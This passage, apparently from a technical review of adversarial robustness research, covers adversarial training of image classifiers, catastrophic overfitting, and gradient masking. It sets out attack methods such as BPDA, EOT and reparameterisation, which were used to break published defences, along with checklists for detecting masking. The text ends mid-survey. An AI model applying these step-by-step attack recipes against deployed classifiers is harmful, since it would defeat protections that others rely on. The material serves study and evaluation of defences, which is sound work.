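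Deep networks break these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks, but that version requires the loss to be convex in the weights, and a deep network's loss is not.

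PGD also finds local maxima, not the global one. The reply is to shrink $S$ to a region where the local maximum is the highest point and apply the theorem there. This is valid, but it shows only that the update helps against an attacker confined to that region.

Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers $\phi$, but this requires the maximiser to be unique. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, and two possible changes to the input give losses of $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so that $\phi(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ the losses tie, and a step against either gradient raises $\phi$. Exact ties should be rare in practice, but their experiments with restarts suggest that near-ties may not be. The evidence that the updates work is therefore mostly empirical. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

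### A hundred thousand restarts

A non-concave function of 3,072 variables can have many local maxima, and the highest may be nearly impossible to find. To test how much this mattered in practice, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. For a given picture and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

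The runs ended at a great many separate peaks of similar height in the loss landscape. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the directions to them from the original picture were nearly at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

If the peaks in the loss are all about equally high, an attacker doesn't need to find the highest one, and one run of PGD does nearly as well as a hundred thousand runs. This made the search look tractable. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only first-order gradients.

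The experiment doesn't rule out a narrow, much higher peak in the loss, as they acknowledged. Random starts cover less of the region than their number suggests, because a random point in a 3,072-dimensional box typically lies only about 1% of the way from the centre towards any particular corner. A network with masked gradients could also pass this test. In a high-dimensional version of the distilled one-input model, almost every run would start on the flat part of the loss and stay there, so the final losses would cluster at zero. Clustering is therefore evidence that PGD has found the maximum only if there is some other reason to trust the gradient.

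Small differences between peaks in the loss can determine whether an attack succeeds on a picture near the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 93.2% of test digits correctly under PGD with 40 steps and one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks

Other attacks on the two networks, including SPSA, did no better than PGD. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit loss left the MNIST network at 94.0% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network at 46.8%, while 20-step PGD with cross-entropy left the CIFAR-10 network at 45.8%. Transfer attacks from an independently trained copy left the CIFAR-10 network at 64.2%, so its own gradient was more useful to an attacker than the copy's. One-step training had produced the opposite pattern, with transfer attacks succeeding more often than attacks that used the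 network's own gradient.

Mądry and colleagues also trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture on examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The resulting network correctly classified 90.3% of clean pictures, 95.1% of fast-gradient examples and 0.0% of PGD examples. It had almost certainly learned to misdirect the fast-gradient attack, since it was more accurate on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones.

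Robust training also needed larger networks. Small MNIST networks that classified clean digits well after ordinary training gave the same answer for every input when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean images and from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

### Thresholds in the MNIST network

The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, it used three, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Together with the ReLU, such a filter computes

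$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a x - b)$$

for each pixel $x$, with constants $a$ and $b$. The output is zero for every pixel darker than $b/a$. If an attacker may add at most 0.3 and a black pixel needs more than that to reach the threshold, no allowed change to that pixel has any effect. The gradient there is zero, and it is right to be zero.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the same filter can mask the gradient. Mądry and colleagues found that the network kept good accuracy against PGD with ℓ2 changes of length up to 4.5, and they presented this as real resistance. But a change of that length can turn 20 black pixels white, and where all three filters output zero, the gradient doesn't indicate that doing so would change the prediction. The ℓ2 result is therefore only a loose upper bound on the network's robustness, and an attack that doesn't rely on the gradient would be a fairer test. A flat stretch of loss protects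 the network only if the attacker's budget is too small to reach past its edge; otherwise it masks the gradient.

Thresholds work unusually well on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the rounded value of at most that 6%. When they added this rounding to an ordinary network, its error rate under a many-step attack was at most 11.4%, similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' network. A gradient attack is a weak test of rounding, but the 6% limit applies to any attack. When they rotated the digits by 20° before the attack, the accuracy of both networks fell to 65%. Photographs have no such simple solution, so the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence for adversarial training in general, even though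 accuracy under attack is only half as high there.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020 one-step training made a comeback. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, changed little in the recipe: the attack starts from a point drawn uniformly from the allowed region, takes one gradient step slightly longer than the budget, and clips the result. With other tricks for fast training, this reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, whereas Mądry and colleagues' original procedure would have taken about 83 hours on the same hardware. The method was sensitive to details:

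| Training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

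The PGD attack in these tests used 50 steps and 10 restarts. For small MNIST networks and a budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues could also compute the exact robust accuracy. It was 96.8% for the one-step network, close to the 97.53% measured with PGD, so one-step training can produce real robustness.

The two zeros in the table are cases of what they named catastrophic overfitting, in which training goes well for a while and then the network's accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data). *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tested only with the one-step attack would think the network had become twice as robust.

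"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" tracked the loss landscape using gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at the picture and the gradient at a random point in the allowed region. A value of 1 means that the loss is linear there and a single step finds the maximum. The average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, which shows when in training the network reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had described.

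Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse when they trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it gives the network more varied examples, including some inside the allowed region rather than only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD examples onto the corners during training. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the added variety did not improve it.

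Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the total change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With the recommended settings, the typical change is as long as a step of about 7/255 per pixel, instead of 8/255. Plain one-step training with steps of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. (Both runs stopped before any collapse.)

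*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that recovery from collapse matters more. It trained a network without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed, and the network stayed robust through several collapses. The two accounts are compatible, since shorter steps can make collapse rarer while another mechanism helps the network recover. Neither account implies that a random start always prevents collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but that accuracy at 10/255 was zero.

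### GradAlign

If collapse shows up as a loss of gradient alignment, training can penalise that loss directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, adds a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

to the training loss, where $\eta$ is a random change within the budget. In the cubic example, the slope is 0.2 at the picture and −0.25 at $t = 0.5$. The cosine between them is −1, so the penalty at that point takes its largest value, 2. Because the term depends only on the gradient's direction, the network can't reduce it by shrinking the gradient, as it could with a penalty on the gradient's size.

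With GradAlign, one-step training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any perturbation limit up to 16/255, or at 24/255 and 32/255 in further tests. It also did not collapse when training ran for 200 epochs. The resulting models were nearly as robust as those from ten-step PGD training. But GradAlign requires second derivatives, so it takes three times as long as plain one-step training. By Wong and colleagues' timings, an epoch of seven-step PGD training takes only about four times as long as a one-step epoch, so GradAlign uses up most of the time that one-step training saves.

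### SORA

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same warning without the extra computation. They noticed that collapsed networks overfit to a particular step size. A network trained with a budget of 8/255 had high accuracy against one-step changes of 6/255 but low accuracy against changes of 2/255. Training had lowered the loss at the distance where perturbed examples usually landed, but left a region of errors closer to the original inputs.

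Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the input gradient where the attack starts and the input gradient where it lands. One-step training computes the first to make the attack, and the second is a by-product of the weight update, so the measure costs almost nothing. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$,

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left\|\left(\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}\right)_{\perp g}\right\|^2$$

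where $g$ is the gradient, $H$ is the Hessian, and the subscript keeps only the part at right angles to $g$. It therefore measures how far curvature turns the gradient during the step. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD and under the one-step attack visibly separated. Gradient alignment gave the warning at the same time, but at a higher cost.

SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let $p$ be the sign of the gradient $g$ at the start of the attack, and $g'$ the gradient where it lands. The slope along $p$ is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p^Tg'$ at the end. If the loss along that line is a parabola, its peak lies at

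$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^T g'/\|g\|_1}$$

where $\alpha_0$ stands for the length of the step between the two measurements. The method fixes $\alpha_0$ at 0.02 and never lets $\alpha^*$ exceed twice the budget, or 16/255. If the slope drops to zero during the step, the formula gives 0.02, or about 5/255. If the slope keeps at least 68% of its starting value, SORA uses the maximum. The slope ratio is a running average over earlier batches, so no extra pass is necessary, and each pixel's actual step is a random number between 0 and $\alpha^*$.

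On CIFAR-10, SORA took the maximum step for nearly all of training, which suggests that the loss stayed close to linear. It did much better than earlier fast methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which other fast methods collapse. At 8/255, SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 1.89% for AAER. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the results were closer, at 18.56% for SORA, 15.52% for N-FGSM and 17.18% for AAER. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for all datasets, and a search for better ones found none that fixed the earlier methods on PathMNIST without making them worse on other datasets.

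The paper attributes the method's success partly to variety in the step sizes, but in its own tests the curvature rule mattered much more. On PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% for the full method, 45.35% without the random step sizes, and 17.23% without the step calculated by the curvature rule. The full method's accuracy was also about ten percentage points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack on the same dataset. AutoAttack is a stronger test, so some gap is normal, but one this wide is a reason to suspect that the network still hides some of its errors from PGD.

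### Masking in TRADES

A gap between PGD and AutoAttack also exposed masking in a popular many-step method. TRADES, which dates from 2019, trains on the sum

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\ f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures, and the second rewards giving the same answer after an attack. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network several times on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these accuracies at 8/255:

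| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scores better than the stable one on clean images and under PGD, but is about half as robust. Square Attack, which never uses the gradient, found many errors that PGD missed. Researchers often keep the version of a network that scores best under PGD during training, which favours versions with masked gradients.

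Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With batches of 256 pictures, all 10 runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, 7 of 10 at $\beta = 3$, and none at $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the problem worse. It was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at $\beta = 1$ and none at higher values. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, lists the finding as directly contradicting the common assumption that TRADES is safe. That is a fair warning about untested settings, but the results don't show that most published TRADES networks have masked gradients.

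Training against a ten-step attack, then, can still produce the degenerate solution. In TRADES, the attack alters a picture to increase the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and altered versions, while training reduces that difference. Li and colleagues suspect that the network learns to defeat only this attack. When the instability began, the weight gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the clean-picture term stayed steady. In some epochs, accuracy was higher on the attacked training pictures than on the clean ones, as in one-step training.

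To detect the problem during training, they used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). At the point $x^k$ where an attack ends, with gradient $g$, it is

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ (x + \delta - x^k)^T g$$

FOSC uses the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. It is near zero if the attack has converged, and large if the gradient keeps changing direction and the attack does not converge. When FOSC passed a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the pictures in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which moved the network out of the rugged region. Across the unstable seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 27.6% to 24.5%, about the same as in regular runs.

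FOSC detects gradient masking only where the loss is rugged. If the gradient is zero, as in a distilled network, FOSC is also zero, just as it is for an attack that has worked perfectly.

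## Obfuscated gradients and the 2018 case study

In one-step training and TRADES, the network learns to mask the gradient, but other defences mask it because of how they are built, whatever weights training produces. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect "obfuscated gradients" and checked how common it was. They examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

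Athalye and colleagues distinguish three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains an operation such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the defence makes each time it classifies a picture.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, in which backpropagation multiplies so many factors that the result is huge or close to zero.

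### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the value is above $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But the encoding changes only when a pixel value crosses a threshold, so its derivative is zero between thresholds.

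Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker chooses a differentiable function $g$ that roughly matches the troublesome layer, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the picture through the real, defended classifier and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate as usual until the calculation reaches the troublesome layer.
3. Use the derivative of $g$ in place of that layer's own derivative, and continue back to the input.
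4. Take a gradient step and repeat.

Many defences process the picture before classifying it, and the result is close to the original. The simplest $g$ is then the identity function, whose derivative is 1, so the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed picture and applies it to the unprocessed one.

The toy model from the start of the report shows how this works. Suppose a defence rounds both inputs to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classifying them. The attacker starts at $(0.8,\ 0.4)$, takes steps of 0.06 per input and treats the rounding as the identity on the backward pass:

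| Steps taken | Input | After rounding | Loss | True gradient | BPDA gradient | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.513 | (0, 0) | (−0.80, 1.20) | Class 1 |
| 1 | (0.74, 0.46) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.513 | (0, 0) | (−0.80, 1.20) | Class 1 |
| 2 | (0.68, 0.52) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.04 | (0, 0) | (−1.29, 1.94) | Class 2 |

The first step does not change the rounded value, but the BPDA gradient still points the same way, so the attacker's second step continues in that direction and crosses the rounding threshold. Ordinary PGD would never move from the same starting point.

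The attacker uses the substitute only on the backward pass because the forward pass must compute the real classifier's prediction. Using the identity on both passes means attacking the model without its rounding. That model already predicts class 2 at $(0.71,\ 0.49)$, so the attacker would stop there, but the defended model rounds this input back to $(0.8,\ 0.4)$ and classifies it correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that substituting on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence described below.

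For thermometer encoding, they replaced each step with a ramp that has slope 1 above its threshold and slope 0 below it. (Their formula rounds the ramp down to recover the code, which would make every entry 0. Rounding up gives the intended result.) The inventors' own attack had reduced an encoded CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50% with perturbations of up to 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced it to 0% at the same limit and to 1% at half that limit.

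The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. In their own tests, adversarial examples transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, a warning that the 80% figure was too high. BPDA lowered it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had been trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

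### Stochastic gradients and EOT

One of the randomised defences resizes each 299 × 299 ImageNet picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros at a random position to make it 331 × 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. When its inventors attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns, the network kept 32.8% accuracy on pictures it had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on a larger selection "computationally impossible".

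Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss over all the patterns by sampling them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

where each $t_i$ is a random transformation. The attack has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ transformations from the distribution the defence uses.
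2. Backpropagate through the classifier and each transformation, and average the $n$ gradients.
3. Take a gradient step with the average, then repeat with new draws.

Suppose one pixel's derivative varies from draw to draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of $n$ draws has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the true derivative is 0.02 and the noise is normally distributed with $\sigma = 0.1$, a single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time, an average of 25 draws 16%, and an average of 100 draws 2%. As with gradients estimated from scores, an attack can work with far fewer than 100 draws.

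EOT reduced the resizing defence's accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and the classifier gave every picture the wrong label chosen for it. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong in all ten trials. They concluded that the attack used by the defence's inventors had overfitted to its fixed patterns, which EOT avoids by drawing new ones at each step.

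### Long computations and reparameterisation

Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, uses a network $G$, called a generator, that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. To classify a picture $x$, the defence uses gradient descent to look for the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, and then classifies $G(z)$. An attacker who backpropagates through this search has to go through every step. If each step multiplies the derivative by 0.9, a hundred steps shrink it to 0.003% of its size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, they magnify it almost 14,000 times. The defence's inventors ran Carlini and Wagner's attack this way, with no limit on the size of the change, and it fooled the strongest version of the defence less than 5% of the time.

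Reparameterisation avoids the search. Let $g$ be the step that cleans the picture. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Setting $x = h(z)$ and searching over $z$ means that the attacker never has to differentiate $g$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself:

1. Find the $z$ for which $G(z)$ is closest to the original picture.
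2. Starting from there, use gradient descent on $z$ to minimise $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$, where $x$ is the original picture and $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets $G(z)$ wrong.
3. Submit $G(z)$ as the adversarial example.

According to the appendix of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, this attack always succeeded, took less than a minute per picture and needed changes 1.46 times as large as those that fool an undefended network. But it defeats only an ideal Defense-GAN with a perfect search. The real search is imperfect and moves the adversarial picture enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real system with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 55%. They allowed changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 4.0, whereas changes averaging 1.45 were enough to fool an undefended network.

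PixelDefend has a similar structure. It cleans a picture with a generative model, an idea that diffusion purifiers later adopted. The PixelDefend paper described end-to-end attacks as impractical because of vanishing gradients and heavy computation, and reported 46% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 9%, which agrees with the SPSA result.

### The nine defences

| Defence | Obfuscation | Dataset | Budget | Remaining accuracy |
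|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0%* |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2, per pixel) | 0%* |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0%* |
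| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9%* |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2, per pixel) | 55%** |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

One asterisk marks defences whose inventors also proposed combining them with adversarial training. The figures are for the defence alone, so the combined system may do better. In the two CIFAR-10 cases, though, any improvement would come from adversarial training, because thermometer encoding made it worse and PixelDefend added no robustness to it.

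The two asterisks on Defense-GAN mean that its underlying principle has 0% accuracy, although the real system kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues therefore describe it as partially broken. The 55% is only an upper bound on its robustness, and the protection seems to come from the imprecision of the search, which is a poor reason to trust the defense.

The input transformations included cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from patches of other pictures. The attacks used EOT for the random transformations, BPDA for the non-differentiable ones, and both methods for those that were random and non-differentiable.

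Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure used to detect adversarial examples by their distances to neighbouring examples. Its inventors said they had not intended it as a defence. Gradient descent failed against it because the nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the picture. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

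Neither form of adversarial training fell below the accuracy its inventors had reported. The cascade version, which trains one network partly on adversarial examples made against another, is much weaker than ordinary PGD training, keeping 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 where PGD training keeps over 70%. The PGD-trained network's 47% was lower than the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding, but it was the only CIFAR-10 result at 0.031 that held up under attack.

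### A mistake in the study

One of the nine results, on stochastic activation pruning, was wrong when published. This defence randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, keeping large values more often than small ones. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the 2018 reimplementation did not average the defence's output over many passes, as it should have. Without this step, the reimplementation reached normal accuracy only with a different setting.

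The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, reaching its target label less than half the time even after 10,000 steps. Examples computed on the same network without pruning reached their target labels 70% of the time, which suggested that the pruning was masking the gradient. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, keeping the pruning on the forward pass but omitting it on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

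The original conclusion therefore held, but EOT alone had not established it. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA is not a "magic black-box" either, because it uses an incorrect gradient and in many cases weakens the attack.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five kinds of behaviour that suggest a defence is obfuscating its gradient:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
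2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so extra knowledge should never hurt.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change do not always succeed. With no limit, an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so any failure is the attack's fault. Defense-GAN showed this sign.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget is a very poor way to search, and a working gradient should beat it.
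5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. The larger region contains the smaller one, so every adversarial example in the smaller region is still available. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports non-monotonic results of this kind for one of its ballot classifiers.

In each sign, an attack that should be at least as strong as another does worse, so it must be failing. Seeing the attacks come out in the expected order doesn't show that they work, because the defence may have weakened all of them. Athalye and colleagues said that the list might not cover every case.

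Researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, provided a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its inventors' tests had shown none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained versions of it on ImageNet pictures, then attacked them with ten-step PGD, with and without EOT. These are the accuracies for noise in the weights, with one learned noise level per layer:

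| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

At 4/255, the ResNet-50 with noise was more than six points less robust than the same network without noise, although it had seemed almost ten points more robust. Every other version tested also fell below its noiseless baseline under PGD with EOT.

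Such a defence could pass the five tests because its noisy gradient is right on average. More steps and larger budgets therefore still help, and the gradient still beats random guessing. The noise weakens all the gradient attacks but doesn't change their order. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks, but caution that this would not catch every case either. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* raises a different objection, that the checklist's yes-or-no answers don't show how strong the masking is or what has happened to the loss surface.

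### The checklist in 2026

Papers still use the checklist as evidence that their defenses don't rely on obfuscated gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a module that rescales a network's internal values. It reports that more steps and larger budgets make the attack stronger, and that the black-box Square Attack does worse than the white-box attacks in AutoAttack.

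Their own results give a reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, the module raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. About two thirds of the apparent gain therefore disappeared. The gap between accuracy under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack also grew from 3 to almost 10 points. The module may well help a little, but the three checks it passed did not show how much PGD had exaggerated the benefit.

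*Fluently Lying* (2026) relies mainly on the second sign. It tests an object detector built from spiking neurons, which send pulses instead of continuous values. White-box attacks affected the detector but transfer attacks did not, which the paper calls inconsistent with obfuscation. But a failed transfer attack is weak evidence, and the paper leaves query attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

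*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of attention models based on quantum circuits, uses the checks more sensibly, since it rules out a claim of robustness if any of four fails. All 50 test cases passed, but one check could not have failed. It tests whether the highest loss found rises or stays level as the budget grows, and the attack carries its best results over from smaller budgets, so that loss can never fall. When PGD ran separately at each budget, the loss fell at some point in 5 of 40 distinct cases. Each case also tested only one example.

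### Quantised networks

Gradients can also shatter in networks with no defence, such as quantised networks, which round their weights and often their internal values to save memory. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites earlier work in which 8-bit networks resisted some standard attacks better than the full-precision originals, but notes that this work had not adapted the attacks to quantised hardware.

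*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied the extreme case, in which each weight is either −1 or 1. Under PGD at 8/255, an ordinary VGG-16 network had 0.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With binary weights, its accuracy was 47.32%, about the same as that of a network trained for robustness. With binary activations as well, it was 78.01%. Restarting the attack 20 times lowered these two accuracies only to 38.49% and 59.26%.

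Tests of another binary network, a ResNet-18, covered some of the warning signs of gradient masking. Adding steps did not strengthen the attack, and adversarial examples made on a full-precision network worked better than those made directly on the ResNet-18. Both results suggest masking. A larger perturbation budget did strengthen the attack, so anyone who checked only that would have missed the problem.

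Gupta and Ajanthan blame vanishing gradients more than shattered ones. Training a network with binary internal values already requires a substitute derivative for the rounding, much like the one in BPDA, so an attacker can reuse it. The remaining obstacle was that binary weights can produce very large logits, which saturate the softmax as in defensive distillation. Much as with distillation, the attacker can overcome this by multiplying the logits by a small constant $\beta$. One way to choose $\beta$ is to maximise the size of the Hessian, since a gradient that changes quickly with the input can't remain at zero. With rescaled logits, PGD reduced the accuracy of the binary-weight VGG-16 to 0.00% and that of the fully binary one to 0.02% or less.

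The method used to get around gradient masking has to suit the cause of the masking. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* lists EOT as one option for quantised networks, but averaging derivatives that are all zero still gives zero. The other options it suggests, black-box and transfer attacks, do not have this problem.

Milder quantisation may not mask gradients. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit networks that classify brain-wave recordings. One network's accuracy fell to 22.57% under direct attacks and 22.78% under attacks computed on its full-precision version. The gradient of a version trained with quantisation in mind had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the full-precision gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan likewise found no masking in binary ImageNet networks that kept their first and last layers at full precision.

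Spiking networks have the same difficulty as binary ones, because a neuron either fires or doesn't. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that vanishing gradients make the usual tests of these networks unreliable, and proposes a substitute derivative that adapts during the attack. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that trains neurons to stay away from the narrow range around the firing threshold where the substitute derivative is nonzero. On one CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0.88% to 20.55%. Some of the gain may be real, because neurons far from their thresholds are harder to flip, but the training also removes much of the gradient that PGD uses.

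Flat regions of the loss also hinder defenders. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) examined Neural Cleanse, a tool that uses gradient descent to look for hidden triggers planted in a network during training. The tool worked on full-precision networks but failed on their 8-bit versions.

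## Measuring and reducing curvature, 2018–2026

A distilled or heavily quantised network can have a flat loss around a picture even when it misclassifies very similar pictures. Adversarially trained networks also have flatter losses than ordinary ones, but attacks of every type find fewer errors in them. From 2018, researchers measured the curvature of the loss in these robust networks, then trained other networks to have similar curvature. If the curvature itself makes a network robust, this training should produce robust networks without using adversarial examples.

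### Curvature from two gradients
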